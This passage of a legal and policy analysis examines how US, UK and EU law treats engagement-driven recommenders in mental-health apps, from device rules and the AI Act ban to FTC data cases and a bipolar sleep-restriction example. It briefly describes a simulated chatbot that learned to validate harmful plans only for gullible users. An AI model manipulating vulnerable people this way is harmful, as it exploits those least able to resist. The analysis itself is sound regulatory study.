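| UK | diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, among other purposes | Well-being software, and tools that only present simple information |

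None of these definitions depends on whether a product optimises for engagement. Suppose two companies license the same recommender and the same 200 exercises. One advertises "a calmer day" and the other "treatment for generalised anxiety disorder". The second product is probably a medical device and the first probably is not, even though both rank exercises by predicted completions and would show the same person the same exercise.

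The boundary is less clear in practice because many apps mention depression or anxiety without promising to treat them. In the US, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists stress and sleep management among general wellness uses, provided the product is low-risk. The FDA has also chosen not to enforce device rules on some software for people with a diagnosis, such as an app that offers a "skill of the day" to help patients with depression, anxiety or other psychiatric conditions keep up their coping skills. A recommender that picks one exercise each morning does much the same thing.

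In the UK, whether an app is regulated as a medical device depends on its purpose and how much its software does, according to 2025 guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA. A digital leaflet about depression would normally fall outside device law. Software that analyses a person's answers and tailors treatment to them is much more likely to count as a device. In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions often needs approval from an independent body before it can be sold.

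Medical-device law can address contraindications directly. Somryst, a prescription insomnia app that the FDA cleared in 2020, uses sleep restriction. Its labelling warns against use by people whose illness sleep restriction could worsen, such as people with bipolar disorder. A wellness app could offer a very similar lesson without the warning.

The definitions also give developers who want to avoid regulation a reason to learn less about their users. The safety systems proposed by Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues and others need an estimate of how ill or at risk a user is. Software that estimates whether someone is entering a suicidal crisis resembles software for diagnosis, monitoring or prediction, so adding it could turn a wellness product into a medical device. Simple questions with fixed exclusion rules are less likely to change the product's status, though a regulator would look at the whole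 product.

### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act applies to wellness products and medical devices alike. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities and so distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For the ban to apply to a recommender, a regulator would have to establish four things:

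1. *The software is an AI system.* It must infer from data how to produce outputs such as recommendations. A model trained on users' completions would normally qualify, but a list of rules written entirely by clinicians would not.
2. *The vulnerability comes from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation.* Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so schizophrenia and bipolar disorder would usually count. A few weeks of low mood might not, and the position of substance use disorder is less clear.
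3. *The system exploits the vulnerability and materially distorts the person's behaviour.* The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so developers need not have intended it.
4. *Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely.* A relapse or a manic episode would be a strong candidate, while brief irritation would not.

The recovery app learned to show a man drinking stories during his cravings because he was most likely to open them then. If his addiction counts as a disability, the app comes close to meeting all four conditions. The simulated chatbot learned to validate harmful plans only for gullible users. A chatbot like it would also come close if a company released it and its users' gullibility came from a disability.

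The app showed the invented exercise A to everyone, and it injured two people. The software did not take their illness into account, which is hard to call exploitation. The ban therefore works much better against recommenders that have learned to target a weakness than against those that take no account of illness, which are probably the more common problem in mental-health apps.

The Act's introductory text adds that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards. An app that urged an anxious user to face a feared situation would influence their behaviour, but for a recognised clinical purpose.

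### Health data sent to advertisers

US regulators have acted against mental-health and addiction services several times, mostly over how they handled people's data. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most apps that people download for themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with many such companies under its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices.

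| Company | Service | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp (2023) | Online counselling | Shared email addresses and health-questionnaire information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising, after promising privacy | $7.8 million for customers, and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |
| Cerebral (2024) | Online psychiatry and therapy | Sent the data of nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok | More than $7 million, and a ban on using health data for most advertising |
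| Monument (2024) | Online treatment for alcohol addiction | Disclosed the health data of up to 84,000 people to companies such as Meta and Google, after promising confidentiality | A $2.5 million penalty, suspended because it could not pay, and a ban on sharing health data for advertising |

The BetterHelp case also involved something like a recommender. According to the FTC, the company used the email addresses of people who had been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements. This is much like collaborative filtering, with the advertisement as the recommended item.

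In the Monument case, the FTC also relied on a 2018 law against deception in the treatment of substance use disorders. People in recovery therefore have somewhat more protection from false promises than most other app users.

None of these cases were about what a company's software recommended to its own patients. If Monument had kept every answer to itself and used it to rank forum threads by predicted clicks, the FTC would have had no case about sharing data with advertisers, even if the threads harmed people trying to stop drinking. The FTC could in principle call a dangerous recommendation unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits did not outweigh.

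Data-protection law in the EU and UK places more limits on how a company uses data internally. An app generally needs explicit consent to use health information, whether for ranking or advertising. But a recommendation can still harm a user who has consented, and since the Court of Appeal's decision in RTM's case, a user's addiction has no bearing on whether their consent is valid in the UK.

### State laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

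Several US states have passed laws on chatbots for therapy or companionship. The following laws, all from 2025, would each apply to a recommender only in limited circumstances.

| State and start date | Main rule | Would it cover an app that recommends exercises? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and suppliers may not sell users' health information | Only if it includes such a chatbot |
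| Nevada, July 2025 | Companies may not present an AI system as able to provide professional mental-health care | Only if the company makes such a claim |
| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they must approve any treatment recommendations that AI generates | Probably not, if the company offers it as self-help |
| New York, November 2025 | AI companions must have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts | Only if it includes a companion chatbot |
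| California, January 2026 | Similar rules on suicidal thoughts, plus reminders for minors to take breaks | Only if it includes a companion chatbot |

The Illinois law comes closest to regulating the choice of treatment. If a therapist's software automatically sent patients a new exercise each week, the therapist would have to review and approve each one. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a company could probably offer the same exercises directly to the public, including people without a therapist, with no professional review.

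Utah's law is the most relevant to engagement as a business model because it also limits how companies can use what people tell a mental-health chatbot to target them with advertisements. It does not prevent companies from using the same messages to keep people talking.

New York's and California's rules on suicidal thoughts deal with one serious danger that all users share. They would not help with a contraindication such as a history of mania, because a user about to try sleep restriction may not have mentioned suicide.

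### US verdicts on platform design

Lawsuits can reach design choices that no regulator has reviewed. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms at that age. The Los Angeles verdict was worth $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

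A jury found Meta and Google liable for designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that on 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed. Until a higher court rules, the verdict shows what one jury accepted and does not bind other courts.

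Every defendant settled in a second test case, in which a single jury was due to hear the claims of Kadence, aged 18, and Shawna, aged 16. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the planned opening statements, Meta followed in late October and Snap on 2 November, according to Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026). The terms are confidential. One of the two plaintiffs had accused Meta of causing her depression and eating disorder, according to the headline of Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), but the settlement leaves the question of cause unanswered.

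A coalition of state attorneys general also took Meta to trial on 18 August, according to *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026).

Critics dispute both the science and the law behind the verdicts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly rejected the verdicts' scientific premise. It also argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers avoided Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. The scientific criticism has some merit, since the studies of TikTok feeds described earlier could not show that a feed had made anyone ill. But a jury has to decide what happened to one person, and it may see records and medical evidence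 that surveys don't contain.

The legal criticism matters less for most health apps. A developer that writes its own exercises could not easily rely on Section 230, because the harmful content would be its own. But it would be hard to argue that an app is addictive when most people abandon it within weeks. An injured user would have a better case arguing that the developer carelessly let the app recommend something dangerous.

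### A worked case: sleep restriction and bipolar disorder

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder, who has been well for two years, downloads a sleep app. Its questions cover how she has been sleeping, but not whether she has ever had a manic episode. The recommender shows her the lesson on sleep restriction first because many users finish it. She cuts her time in bed to five hours, becomes manic and spends three weeks in hospital.

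The rules that apply depend heavily on how the company sells the app.

| | Sold for "better sleep" | Sold as a treatment for insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| US | Probably no FDA review; the FTC could act on false or unfair practices; she could sue under state law | FDA rules on evidence, warnings and reports of serious injuries |
| UK | Consumer law and a possible negligence claim | Medical-device rules enforced by the MHRA |
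| EU | Consumer law and a possible claim for compensation; the AI Act ban probably does not apply | Medical-device rules, often with independent approval before sale |

In the US, the company would argue that sleep management is a wellness use. The FDA could respond that sleep restriction is not low-risk for everyone and that the app should have come under medical device rules. The user would still need to bring her own claim to get compensation. None of the state chatbot laws in the earlier table would help her if the app only ranked its own lessons and did not claim to provide therapy.

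In the UK, she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the lesson caused the episode. The known link between lost sleep and mania would help her, but bipolar disorder can also recur with no obvious trigger. Her case would be stronger if the app had asked about mania, recorded her answer and recommended the lesson anyway. UK consumer law recognises that a person's mental health can make them vulnerable, but it mainly concerns unfair practices that affect what people buy or agree to.

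In the EU, the DSA duties would not apply, because the app shows its own lessons and has too few users. The case would probably not meet the third condition of the AI Act's ban, because the recommender took no account of her illness and so did not exploit it. That might change if the recommender had learned that people with her pattern of late-night use complete more lessons, and had targeted them for that reason.

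She may have a better route to compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and covers medically recognised harm to psychological health. She would not have to prove that the company was careless, but would normally have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her illness. The app's failure to ask about mania could be the defect. If the company had placed the app on the market earlier, the old rules would apply, and it has long been disputed whether they cover software.

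All of these claims would come after her stay in hospital. If the company sold the app only for better sleep, it could probably have launched in all three places without any regulator checking whether the app asked about mania.
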